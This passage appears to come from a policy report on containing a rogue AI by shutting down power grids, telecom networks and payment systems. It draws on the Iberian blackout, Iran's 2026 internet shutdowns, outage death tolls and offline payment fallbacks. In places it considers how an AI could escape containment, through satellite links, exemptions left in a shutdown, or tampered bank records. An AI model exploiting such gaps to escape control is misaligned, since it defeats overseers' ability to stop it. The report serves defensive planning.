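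Recovery was easier for the Ukrainian engineers because the national grid was still running and others were balancing it, so they only had to reconnect their customers. They were also used to working at substations. Kim Zetter (2016) noted in *Wired* that many American control systems have no manual backup, so a similar attack there could take longer to undo. The Ukrainian distributors ran with limited remote control for months, which is encouraging for anyone planning to keep local networks going without trusted computers, although they did not have to run a whole country's grid that way.

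The attackers also stopped after one afternoon. An adversarial AI system with the same access might reopen breakers as fast as crews could close them. Engineers would have to disconnect the remote controls before restoring power, and would then need staff at every important substation.

### Intact equipment and destroyed equipment

Ukraine has since suffered much worse outages. Russian strikes between March and May 2024 knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, and Ukrainians lived with power cuts of many hours a day for months. In 2015 the equipment still worked and engineers regained control of it in an afternoon, but in 2024 it was destroyed and they had to find, build or import replacements. Puerto Rico's utility faced the same problem in 2017, when Hurricane Maria brought down much of the island's network. The utility took about 11 months to reconnect its last customers.

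Switching off the power to contain an AI would leave the equipment intact, so the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid is a better guide to the repairs needed than the strikes of 2024. But an attacker who controls a grid's computers can also break its machines. In a 2007 test, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its breakers out of step with the grid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance for companies that run essential services, lists other attacks of this kind, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Triton, which targeted systems protecting human life at a Saudi petrochemical plant. If an AI got into a grid's control system, a government that waited too long to disconnect it might turn an outage of days into one of months.

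### The Iberian collapse of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first on the continent's main grid in which rising voltage drove the cascade. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts, including regulators, published its final report in March 2026.

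Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and too much of it raises the voltage. The voltage varied unusually that morning. Shortly after noon, and again at 12:19, power began to oscillate between parts of the grid. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain, but both steps also raised the voltage. From about 12:18 they asked several power stations how quickly they could start up. The fastest needed an hour and a half, so the operators scheduled it for 14:00.

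The grid collapsed 15 minutes later. Small generators began to disconnect at 12:32, and just before 12:33 a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 megawatts. Some of the disconnected plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected to protect themselves. The voltage stayed more than 10 percent above normal for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced on the blog gruizlegal (2026). European incident rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. Equipment that could have lowered the voltage was available, but heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that operators had to switch it on manually, which was far too slow for such a rapid failure.

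With so much generation gone, the frequency dropped from 49 to 48 hertz in under a second and a half. Relays cut off customers in six steps as it fell, which helps when supply is short but could not fix the excess voltage. The lines to France disconnected automatically, which protected the rest of Europe. Spain's Balearic Islands also lost their cable connection to the mainland, but their own power stations made up the difference, so nobody there lost power.

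People disagree about who was to blame. The panel found gaps in voltage control and generators that had disconnected too early. Red Eléctrica (2026), which runs Spain's grid, argues that these findings clear it. The rules require the grid to withstand any single failure, and Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections. It also cites simulations in which the grid survived when conventional power stations absorbed more reactive power. Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in clearing itself, but the panel did find that some of those power stations had not met their obligations.

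Fault records were missing, so the panel couldn't work out why certain Spanish plants had disconnected, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. The government's committee took until June 2025 to report that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. During an AI emergency, officials facing a sudden blackout might have to decide within hours whether the AI had caused it.

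### A black start

After a total grid collapse, a large gas, coal or nuclear station can't restart on its own because it needs electricity to run its pumps and fans. Operators therefore usually begin a black start with hydroelectric stations, which need little more than a battery or a small diesel generator to open their gates.

Such a station first energises a line and a few customers, forming a small "island" of live grid. Staff then add larger power stations and blocks of customers in turn. An island's voltage rises too high if it has too little demand, and its frequency drops if it takes on too much at once. Demand can also be higher than before the blackout, because fridges and heaters all come on together. Engineers have to match the frequency, voltage and timing of two islands before joining them.

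Spanish operators began restoring power at once, with help from two neighbouring countries. The committee's timeline gives the main steps. The Portuguese times come from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) and *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, an online encyclopedia entry.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | Power arrives from France at a substation in the Basque Country |
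| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | Operators reconnect the first customers, 31 megawatts of demand at Irún |
| 14:34 | After an unexpected disconnection, power returns from Morocco and the southern island starts again |
| 14:46 | All nuclear stations have a secure outside supply |
| 15:14 | The first thermal (fuel-burning or nuclear) unit joins the grid |
| 16:11 | Portugal's first black-start station succeeds |
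| 18:36 | Spain sends power to Portugal |
| 19:53 | The Catalan and Basque islands join |
| 22:30 | About half of Spanish demand is back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | All Spanish transmission substations are live |
| 07:00 | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand is back |

Some people near working substations still had no power. By 22:00, 421 of Spain's 680 substations were working, but the grid was meeting only 43 percent of expected demand, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

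Backup power mostly lasted. Hospitals ran on generators, and the nuclear stations, which need electricity for cooling even when shut down, waited just over two hours for a secure outside supply. But some black-start stations failed to start, and a faulty circuit breaker kept a line between Spain and Portugal out of use for about five hours. The panel wants black-start tests every three years, according to Digital Substation.

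Spain and Portugal recovered very well for a blackout of that size, but their recovery is an optimistic guide to drastic containment because Spain could draw on French power, which arrived 11 minutes after the collapse. Portugal waited more than three and a half hours for its first successful black start, which means restarting a power plant without outside electricity. If several countries shut down their grids together to stop an AI, none of them could supply power to the others.

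### Telephones, batteries and a long wait

Operators can't restart a grid without talking to one another. The control room has to tell each power station how much to produce, and each distribution company how many customers to reconnect and when. If a distributor reconnects a large town before the island, the restarted section of the grid, can carry it, the island may collapse and the restart has to begin again. In Spain and Portugal, grid operators had trouble communicating with several distributors and large users. Particle News' *ENTSO-E final report on Iberian blackout issues 22 fixes* reports that the experts now want at least 24 hours of resilient communications. Ordinary failures can also cut these links. In June, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two case studies for American grid companies, one on a loss of telecommunications caused by poor oversight of a contractor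 and the other on a control system's switch to its backup.

The whole Iberian restoration took less than twenty-four hours. But a government trying to neutralize an AI might keep the power off for weeks before allowing restoration to begin. By then the batteries at substations and telephone exchanges would be flat, and the backup generators at control centres would have needed many fuel deliveries. Crews would have to bring portable generators to substations one at a time before they could operate the breakers. The standard restoration plan is designed for work that begins within minutes, while the batteries are full and the staff are at their desks.

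Authorities would therefore need a separate plan for a long shutdown. They could deliver fuel to key substations and exchanges throughout, or leave a small part of the grid running to keep the batteries charged and the hospitals supplied. The second option looks easier because it avoids a full black start, but it would work only if officials were sure that the AI had no computers on the part left running.

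### How many people die

Officials usually count only deaths that a doctor or coroner has linked to an outage, such as carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator run indoors. This misses many others, including people with heart or lung disease who die at home when the lift stops or they can't reach a clinic. Researchers instead estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect for that place and season. This includes indirect deaths, but the estimate depends on how they calculate the expected number.

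Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, applied the second method to New York City in the 2003 blackout, which lasted a little over a day there. They used daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 and adjusted for weather and season. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent and deaths from disease by 25 percent, for a total of about 90 extra deaths. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of the month, so not all of these people would have died within days anyway.

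The Texas blackouts of February 2021 are the closest case to a deliberate shutdown. Extreme cold disabled power stations as demand for heating peaked. To save the grid, its operator ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand. It said afterwards that the grid had been less than five minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks. The utilities had planned to rotate the cuts, but they had to disconnect so much that some homes stayed cold for days. By mid-March the state had linked 57 deaths to the storm. By the end of the year it had linked 246, about two-thirds of them from hypothermia. BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated about 700 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. The pandemic made it harder to calculate how many deaths would have been expected without the storm.

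The Texas operator could give that order within minutes because cutting off customers to save the grid is a standard part of its job. Colgan and colleagues found no comparable route in American law for cutting power to stop an AI.

Death estimates for Hurricane Maria vary most. Puerto Rico's government at first reported 64 deaths. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed 3,299 households, which had gone without electricity for an average of 84 days by the end of 2017, and estimated 4,645 excess deaths. The range was very wide because the sample included only a few dozen deaths after the storm. About a third of those deaths followed delayed or interrupted medical care. Researchers at George Washington University (2018) used death records, adjusted for the many people who had left the island, and estimated 2,975 excess deaths through February 2018, a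 figure the government adopted.

| Outage | Method | Deaths | Range (95 percent, where given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003, about a day | Excess deaths | About 90 | Rise of 12 to 41 percent in deaths from disease |
| Texas, 2021, up to several days | State count | 246 | None given |
| Texas, 2021 | Excess deaths | About 700 | 426 to 978 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017, months | Household survey, to December | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 |
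| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Death records, to February | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025, under a day | Reported cases | At least 7 | None given |

The Iberian figure of seven deaths, three of them from generator fumes, comes from heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. It is a count of reported cases, so it isn't comparable with the excess-death estimates. Spain normally records about 1,200 deaths a day, so even a 5 percent rise for one day would mean 60 more, and few of them would appear in a list of reported cases.

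The death toll was about 1 per 100,000 people in New York and about 90 per 100,000 in Puerto Rico, using the death-record estimate. Puerto Rico's rate would mean roughly 300,000 deaths across the whole United States, but this is only a rough indication. The hurricane also destroyed homes, roads and water systems, so some of the people who died in Puerto Rico would have died even with the power on. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food and doctors from a mainland that was working normally, and some patients left for treatment there. In a nationwide shutdown, there would be nowhere to send them. Weather also matters, as Texas showed, so the same shutdown order would be much more dangerous in January than in May.

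### Planning for a longer outage

In 2018, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and public officials who advised the US president, examined an outage lasting weeks or months and affecting tens of millions of people. In *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*, it warned that a major grid failure could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and healthcare, as Matthews recalls. It concluded that existing plans and resources would not be enough. It called for households to prepare to manage on their own for up to two weeks, and for a self-powered emergency communications system that every sector could use. It also proposed "community enclaves", where a few essential services would keep working for people nearby. These would suit a deliberate shutdown well, because authorities could choose the enclaves in advance and check that no AI was running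 there.

The council was thinking mainly of physical damage, which repairs would gradually undo. Britain has set a firmer target for restarting an undamaged grid. A 2021 government direction requires the national system operator to be able, by 31 December 2026, to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand across the country within five days. Spain and Portugal recovered much faster than this, but a British operator might have to start without help from abroad. If a government kept the grid off for two weeks as drastic containment, the five days would come on top of that, and it should expect some areas to be without power for nearly three weeks.

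The North American industry rehearses every two years in an exercise called GridEx. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, up from over 250 in 2023, partly because the organisers had made it easier to join, according to SecurityWeek (2025). RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario with a sporting event, drones and military threats. NERC released the lessons in March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Communications had already been a weak point in 2023, when executives recommended exploring ways to keep voice and data links working, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. GridEx prepares companies for attacks after which everyone wants the power restored, but nobody has publicly rehearsed keeping a grid off while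 investigators search for an AI.

### Running in isolation

Recent government guidance is more useful for an emergency in which authorities cut networks but leave the power on. In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre advised operators of essential services to prepare to isolate their vital control systems from all other networks, including the internet, for three months while still serving customers. It also advised them to keep tested copies of their software offline so they can rebuild the systems if an attacker has already got in.

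CISA began its own version, CI Fortify, in May 2026. It tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telecommunications, internet and suppliers will be unreliable and that attackers will have some access to their control networks, according to Route Fifty's *CISA unveils CI Fortify to help secure critical infrastructure during conflicts* (2026). It also tells them to be ready to work in isolation for weeks to months, as TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports. CISA wrote the guidance with foreign hackers in mind, especially China's, but a utility cut off by its own government to stop an AI would need many of the same abilities. Companies don't have to follow the guidance.

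The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published more detailed advice in July with CISA, the FBI and other partners. It gives an example plan for an invented electricity transmission company, which closes its connections in this order:

1. Block remote workers from the control systems.
2. Block remote access from within the company's own sites.
3. Cut every link between the office network and the control network.
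4. Cut the less important links to other control networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company should decide beforehand what would trigger each step, keep a paper copy of the plan, and test all its vital systems together, because testing them one at a time can miss dependencies. For example, a control system may rely on a server on the office network to set its clock or check logins. The agencies also warn that during isolation, systems miss security updates, staff carry in data on portable drives that may be infected, and companies compete for the same fuel and repair crews.

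If enough utilities could run their grids in isolation, a government could cut public networks to contain an AI without also causing a blackout. CISA (2026) presents physical isolation as the most effective protection. But a grid company's substations are spread over a wide area, and many are linked through commercial telephone and data networks. The joint advice for those companies is to encrypt the links and treat the carrier as hostile. Encryption protects against spying and tampering, but the links still fail if the carrier is told to switch off. Grid companies without their own cables would need their carrier lines exempted from the shutdown, and officials would have to accept the risk that the AI could use those lines too. The Australians expect many operators to struggle with complete isolation at first, and there is no public count of how many American utilities could manage it.

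On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It did not name the victims or the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. People are directing these attacks, so they are misuse of AI and not a loss of control over it. But they show that utilities may have to isolate themselves faster than a plan with five deliberate steps allows.

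*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically. Speed is a good reason to do so, but grid companies should apply the advice carefully. In Spain, generators that disconnected automatically to protect themselves helped bring down the grid, and several of them should have stayed connected. Before a utility lets software cut off its control room, it should make sure that the power stations and substations will keep running without the control room.

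## Outages of networks and payments

A network shutdown would stop phones, card terminals and online services even if utilities kept the power on. Telecom companies, cloud providers and software suppliers have all had large outages in places where the electricity stayed on, and these show part of what would follow. Some governments have also shut down their countries' internet, as Iran did for much of the first five months of 2026.

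### Five outages with the power on

| Outage | Reach | How long | What stopped | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, Canada, July 2022 | More than 12 million customers | About 26 hours | Mobile and home internet, debit cards nationwide, some emergency calls | Cash, credit cards, rival networks, public wifi |
| Tonga, January 2022 | About 105,000 people | Five weeks on the main island, about 18 months on some outer ones | Internet and nearly all contact with the outside world | Satellite links, radio |
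| Kyivstar, Ukraine, December 2023 | About 24 million mobile customers | Two to three days for most services, eight for full recovery | Calls, mobile data, some card terminals, cash machines and air-raid alerts | Rival operators' SIM cards, wifi, police loudspeakers |
| CrowdStrike, worldwide, July 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | Hours to about ten days | Flights, medical appointments, some bank and shop systems | Paper records, handwritten boarding passes |
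| Amazon Web Services, worldwide, October 2025 | Thousands of companies | About 15 hours | Apps, websites, some banks' online services | Other providers, or waiting |

Rogers is one of Canada's three big telecom companies. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, dates the outage from 4:58 a.m. on 8 July to 7 a.m. the next day. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter from a router, and the resulting flood of routing data crashed the core of the network. Rogers managed its equipment over the same network, and its engineers used Rogers phones, so they lost access to their tools and contact with one another. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

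Interac, which runs Canada's debit card system, also depended on Rogers, so even shops with another internet provider couldn't take debit cards, and many accepted only cash. Some Rogers customers couldn't reach emergency services because their phones stayed attached to Rogers masts that were still transmitting and didn't switch to a rival network.

Tonga lost its only international undersea cable when a nearby volcano erupted on 15 January 2022. Power returned to most of the main island within days, but a repair ship did not restore the cable until 22 February. Limited satellite connections carried some calls in the meantime. Money from relatives abroad is worth about two-fifths of Tonga's economy, so restoring a link was urgent even though the country could feed itself for a few weeks.

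In Ukraine, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, the largest mobile operator. The security service later said they had been inside the network since at least May. Ukraine's operators had agreed to carry one another's customers during the war, but a phone can't roam until its home network confirms its identity, and the Kyivstar system that does this was down. Customers queued for SIM cards from rival operators. Lviv controlled its street lights over Kyivstar's network, so city workers switched them off by hand.

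CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but crashed computers couldn't receive the correction, so technicians had to restart most of them individually and delete the file. About 97 percent were working again after six days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights because its system for assigning crews couldn't catch up. The technicians had working phones and knew which file to remove, while people searching for hidden copies of an AI would probably have no working phones and not know which files to look for.

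The Amazon outage began when automated software deleted the internet address of a database service in Virginia that many of Amazon's other services depended on. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the backlog lasted until the afternoon, and they had to limit new work so it could clear, much as grid operators limit demand after a blackout. Customers of several British banks had trouble getting into their accounts, but cards mostly kept working in shops because the card networks run their own systems.

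In all five cases, people could turn to something outside the failed system, such as another operator, another bank or a satellite dish. A government that shut down networks across a country would remove those alternatives on purpose.

### Iran's two shutdowns

Iranian authorities cut the country off from the global internet on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. They went further than in earlier shutdowns by also disrupting domestic networks and telephones, according to *Total Blackout* (2026) by Filterwatch, a project that monitors Iranian internet policy. The authorities eased the restrictions later that month but cut access again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. They began restoring it only on 26 May.

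The second shutdown, in spring, was longer but narrower. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that the authorities kept Iran's National Information Network running, which carries domestic services without the global internet. Iranian bank cards already used a domestic system, because sanctions keep Visa and Mastercard out. The spring shutdown is therefore good evidence about cutting a country off from the global internet for three months, but much weaker evidence about switching off the networks inside it, which containing an AI might require if copies were already in the country. The January shutdown is closer to that case, but its most severe phase lasted only about ten days.

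In *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026), Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, calls the country's spring shutdown the longest national one since Libya's, which lasted nearly six months in 2011. He adds that Iran has 15 times as many people as Libya had then.

### What traffic survived

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, used daily scans of the whole internet to count Iranian computers visible from outside. There were about 935,000 before the first shutdown and 10,000 to 11,000, or roughly 1 percent as many, by late March. They date the second shutdown from 1 March, when the collapse was complete, so they count 86 days where others count 88.

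Most of Iran's international traffic passes through one state company's gateway, so the authorities could block it without the cooperation of each internet provider. The gateway silently discarded traffic but kept announcing Iran's routes to the rest of the world, and 80 to 88 percent of the country's address blocks still looked reachable to anyone who checked only the routing tables.

The networks that stayed connected were mostly infrastructure, including the central systems of a mobile operator, the state's backbone network and the gateway itself. Others only seemed to stay connected. ArvanCloud, an Iranian hosting company, served about 98 percent of its connections through sites abroad, which the gateway could not block. An Iranian video company stayed partly reachable because a British content network carried 5 of its 15 address blocks.

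If several countries agreed on a shutdown, each government would want to check that the others had really cut their links, but it would learn almost nothing from routing data. Scans can also be misleading. After each restoration, a device at Iran's gateway sent back false replies on behalf of computers that didn't exist, which made the country look 3.6 times as connected as before the protests.

The authorities also made exceptions to the shutdown. Madory found that almost no traffic entered Iran in the first days of the January shutdown, but that by spring the permitted traffic was orders of magnitude larger. Officials and other favoured users had "white" SIM cards with open access, and telecom companies began selling a "Pro Internet" service to selected customers. Such exceptions relieve the pressure to end a shutdown, which might help a government that needed weeks to neutralize the AI.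 But they would also give an AI inside the country a growing number of ways out each week.

### What Iran's shutdown cost

Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated that the internet shutdown caused $30 million to $40 million a day in direct damage, or $70 million to $80 million including indirect damage, according to ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). The communications minister put the damage at over $35 million a day, Iran International reported. *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* cites an estimate of $37 million from the monitoring group NetBlocks. A deputy minister's figure in Iran Daily's *Deputy minister* was much lower, about $14 million a day, but it covered only direct losses in the digital sector.

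Over 88 days, $35 million a day is about $3 billion and $80 million a day is about $7 billion. Iran's economy produces very roughly $1 billion a day, and Iran International reports that the digital part is 5 to 6 percent of that, or $50 million to $60 million. The direct estimates would mean that more than half of the digital economy stopped, which is plausible. But Kolahi represents businesses that wanted the internet back, and the war, a blockade and inflation were damaging the economy at the same time, so the figures are a rough guide to scale. Even the highest is under a tenth of daily output, while a national power blackout would stop most of that output.

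The losses fell unevenly. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) cites the communications minister as saying that about 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on connectivity. At times, Tehran residents paid around $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, when $2.25 would normally buy 30 gigabytes. In a national survey that a presidential aide published in May, 47.5 percent of respondents reported harm to business or income, 36.1 percent reported disruption to education, and only about 16 percent had noticed no effect, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026).

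Evidence on health is thinner. Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that the shutdown kept people from learning where strikes were happening and how to reach medical care safely. Two Iranian doctors in Austria told DW that hospitals were postponing surgery and interrupting treatment for chronic diseases, and that some Tehran specialists were caring for 200 to 300 patients. One of them linked poor medical coordination to the internet and phone restrictions. The hospitals were also short of staff and losing power after attacks, so these accounts can't show how much harm the shutdown did by itself.

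A communications failure can affect patients by disrupting payments. In Liberties' *Anxious Observers, Trapped*, a clinic in Tehran told the writer that its card terminals were down and that the writer would have to pay by paper transfer form at a bank before being admitted. This worked only because a bank was open nearby and the patient was well enough to go there.

### Ending a shutdown

Iran's reconnection was slow, even though nobody had to search for a hidden opponent first. Early on the second day, traffic reached about 39 percent of its level before the January shutdown, and on the third day about 60 percent, according to Kentik data in Filterwatch's report. Filterwatch suspects that the authorities were still limiting traffic deliberately. The head of the state infrastructure company said that restoring traffic took several days because the disruption had lasted so long. Many people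 then couldn't log in to their Google accounts because the text messages with login codes no longer arrived.

The order to reconnect was also contested. A new committee under the first vice president voted 9 to 2 to restore access. Within a day, a court suspended the committee's authority while it considered whether the government could lawfully have created the committee, but reconnection went ahead anyway. In an AI emergency, a dispute like this could bring networks back before neutralization was complete or delay their return afterward.

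Satellites may make future shutdowns harsher. In September a deputy communications minister in Iran said that if Starlink, the satellite internet service, spread widely there, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) relays the remark from posts on X. If a government were trying to contain an AI whose copies could still communicate by satellite after it had closed the cables, leaders might move from cutting the internet, which costs perhaps a tenth of economic output, to cutting the electricity, which can kill thousands of people.

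### Where a card payment breaks

A card payment in a shop usually involves a customer, a merchant, the customer's bank (the card issuer) and the company that handles the merchant's card payments (the acquirer). The payment usually goes through these steps:

1. The customer puts the card in the terminal and enters a PIN.
2. The card's chip uses a secret key to create a one-time code for this purchase.
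3. The terminal sends the amount and the code to the acquirer.
4. The acquirer passes the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer.
5. The issuer checks the code, the balance and whether anyone has reported the card stolen, and sets the money aside.
6. The answer returns along the same route, normally within seconds.
7. The issuer pays the acquirer, usually a day or two later, and the acquirer pays the shop.

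Steps 3 to 6 need every link to work at the time of payment. A shop with power and a working internet connection still can't take the card if the acquirer's data centre is down. Step 7 can happen later, because businesses are used to waiting for their money. Offline payments take advantage of this by letting the chip make the decision in step 5 and postponing everything that needs a connection.

### Cards that work offline

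Sweden has good reason to want card payments that work offline, because cash accounts for only about 4 percent of its in-store transactions, according to Payment Expert's *Sweden warns banks to improve instant payments or face rules* (2026). In October 2025 the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, agreed a scheme with banks, card networks, acquirers and retailers. The scheme came into effect on 1 July 2026 and should keep card payments for food, medicine and fuel working for up to seven days without data connections.

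The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out two limits. The card issuer bears the risk on a single purchase up to at least 2,000 kronor (about €200), so the shop still gets paid if the customer has no money. The chip also keeps a running total of offline spending, and for new cards the limit on that total must at least match what a household spends on essentials in a week.

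Suppose a card's chip allows 3,000 kronor of offline spending. If its owner spends 1,200 on food, 300 on medicine and 900 on petrol, 600 is left. The chip would then decline a 700-kronor food purchase, however much money the owner had in the bank. The total resets only when the card next connects to the issuer, so no official could raise the limit during an outage.

After the chip approves a purchase, the terminal stores it. When the connection returns, the stored payments go to the acquirer, which pays the merchant and collects from the issuer, as the Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains. Retailers have committed to having enough storage for seven days. The terminal must always try to connect first, to prevent people from using offline payments to spend money they don't have.

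The scheme has mostly practical gaps. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) lists seven participating banks and states that fuel can be bought offline only at staffed petrol stations. Tapping a card or phone doesn't work offline, so customers need their physical card and PIN, and people who leave their cards at home couldn't pay this way. In a September 2025 survey of 2,008 people, 85 percent had recently paid with a physical card and 34 percent with a card stored in a phone, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). *Betalkortet försvinner* (Habbe, 2026) reports that the Riksbank also wants people to have two cards.

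Older cards may have lower limits until the bank updates or replaces them. The Riksbank settles the timetable with each bank separately, so outsiders can't easily judge how many cards are ready. Swish, the phone payment service that 91 percent of respondents had used in the past month, doesn't yet work offline. The Riksbank is studying a solution with Swish and its owner banks.

Iceland launched a similar scheme in July. The Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* (2026) describes offline payments of up to 50,000 krónur a card (roughly €350), though issuers may set a higher limit. Holders of older cards have to make one purchase with their PIN to activate the function, so those who always tap may find during an outage that it was never switched on.

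Offline card payments would suit a containment order that cut networks but left the power on, since terminals need electricity. They would be harder on shops than on customers, because the terminal would store the payments until the networks came back. A shop could sell a week's goods before receiving any money for them. A supermarket chain could probably still get deliveries on credit, but a village pharmacy might not.

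### Cash

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 provides the best recent data on payments failing across a rich country. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a study for the European Central Bank, collects the spending data. Physical card spending in the affected areas fell by an estimated 41 to 42 percent that day. Online shopping fell by about 54 percent and total Spanish consumption by about 34 percent. Spending would probably have fallen further if the power had been out all day, because people shopped normally until the grid failed just after 12:30 p.m.

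Many people could pay only in cash, and only if they already had some. Withdrawals in the blackout area fell sharply as cash machines went offline. In an earlier survey, 39 percent of Spaniards kept a cash reserve at home, so most people apparently had only the cash in their wallets. Withdrawals rose far above normal the next day. They had also surged during the blackout in places that still had power, including the Balearic and Canary Islands, where people seem to have been taking precautions.

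Central banks now give households fairly similar advice about keeping cash. Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest about €70 to €100 per household member, or enough for 72 hours. The Riksbank recommends about 1,000 kronor per adult, Payment Expert reports. Spain's central bank urged households to keep a reserve on the eve of the blackout's first anniversary, according to GPA's *Banco de España advises households to keep a cash reserve* (2026). These sums would pay for at most about a week of food.

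The euro area's banknotes are worth more than 10 percent of a year's output. Even if half are abroad, as some estimates suggest, enough remain in principle to pay for everyday shopping many times over, though a minority of homes hold many of them. Sweden has much less to draw on, with banknotes worth only about 1 percent of its output. If shops paid their staff in cash during an outage, the notes would circulate and last longer than the household figures imply. But shops would have to be willing to open, and they would need tills that work without a computer and enough coins for change.

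Getting more cash to people is harder. Cash machines and bank clerks both have to check the customer's balance. Branches could pay out small fixed sums against an identity card and settle the accounts later, at the risk of paying the same person several times. Vans would also have to deliver the notes, which was hard in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. Finland is exploring cash machines that keep working during a disruption.

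A warning of a network shutdown would set off a rush for cash. Net demand for new banknotes in five euro countries near Russia and Ukraine rose by an estimated 36 percent in the month after the 2022 invasion, although people in several of them rarely use cash day to day. Greece issued nearly €5 billion in banknotes in June 2015, as its debt crisis peaked, and the government then closed the banks and limited withdrawals. A leader planning a shutdown would have to choose between announcing it, which could empty the cash machines within hours, and giving no warning, which would leave people with almost no cash.

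### Finland's reserve accounts

Finland has prepared for a bank losing its systems, perhaps to a cyberattack. A 2022 law requires banks to be able to send copies of their customers' balances to a reserve account system outside the bank. If a bank stays out of action, the Financial Stability Authority, a government agency, can open the reserve accounts. Customers could make everyday payments from these accounts without waiting for the bank to rebuild its systems.

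Unlike cash and offline cards, this system would help if an AI altered or destroyed a bank's records. The copies would show what each customer had owned, much as Estonia's data embassy would for state registers. But payments from the reserve accounts need working networks, so the system would probably be most useful just after a shutdown, when networks had returned but some banks were still unsafe to reconnect. Like Estonia's, the copies could contain tampered records, and investigators might not know when the tampering began.

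### Ireland without banks

Ireland provides the longest modern example of a rich country managing without its banks. From 1 May to 17 November 1970, a pay dispute closed the banks that held most of the country's deposits. Nobody could clear a cheque, that is, collect the money from the writer's account, but people kept writing them. A shopkeeper who accepted one might sign the back and use it to pay a supplier, who might pass it on again.

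In a 1978 study of Ireland's 1970 bank closure, the economist Antoin Murphy argued that personal knowledge replaced the banks' credit checks. The country had about three million people and more than 20,000 shops and pubs, whose owners knew which customers usually paid. About £5 billion in uncleared cheques built up, and bank staff needed about three months to work through them after the banks reopened. Some cheques bounced, but the economy kept growing that year.

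Several conditions made this possible. Electricity, telephones and the post worked. Coins and notes stayed in circulation, and a few smaller and foreign banks remained open. Ireland had also had a shorter bank closure in 1966, so people had some idea of what to expect. People assumed that the banks would eventually reopen and honour the cheques, since their ledgers were intact in locked buildings.

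Few of these conditions would hold in a drastic shutdown. Many Europeans no longer have a chequebook, and a supermarket cashier doesn't know whether a stranger will pay what they owe. Owners of small local shops do know this about their customers, but they sell a much smaller share of the food than they did in 1970. If an AI might have tampered with bank records, people could also doubt that anyone would ever honour a promise to pay.

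Trust between companies may have survived better. Many businesses already deliver goods first and send an invoice due in 30 days or more, the same kind of credit that Irish suppliers gave. A wholesaler that had dealt with a grocer for years could keep delivering for several weeks and record the debts on paper, but it would become nervous once the first invoices fell due and nobody could pay them.

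### How long the fallbacks would last

The table gives rough judgements, assuming that the power stays on and shops can still get goods.

| Fallback | What it needs | How long it might last | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at home | Open shops, tills that work by hand | Three days to a week | Empty wallets, and no way to refill them |
| Offline cards in Sweden | Electricity, a physical card and PIN | About a week | The chip's spending limit, terminal storage, shops short of money |
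| Finland's reserve accounts | Working networks, recent and trustworthy copies | Weeks or longer | A network shutdown, immediately |
| A domestic network like Iran's | Central control of the country's links abroad | Months | An AI already inside the country |
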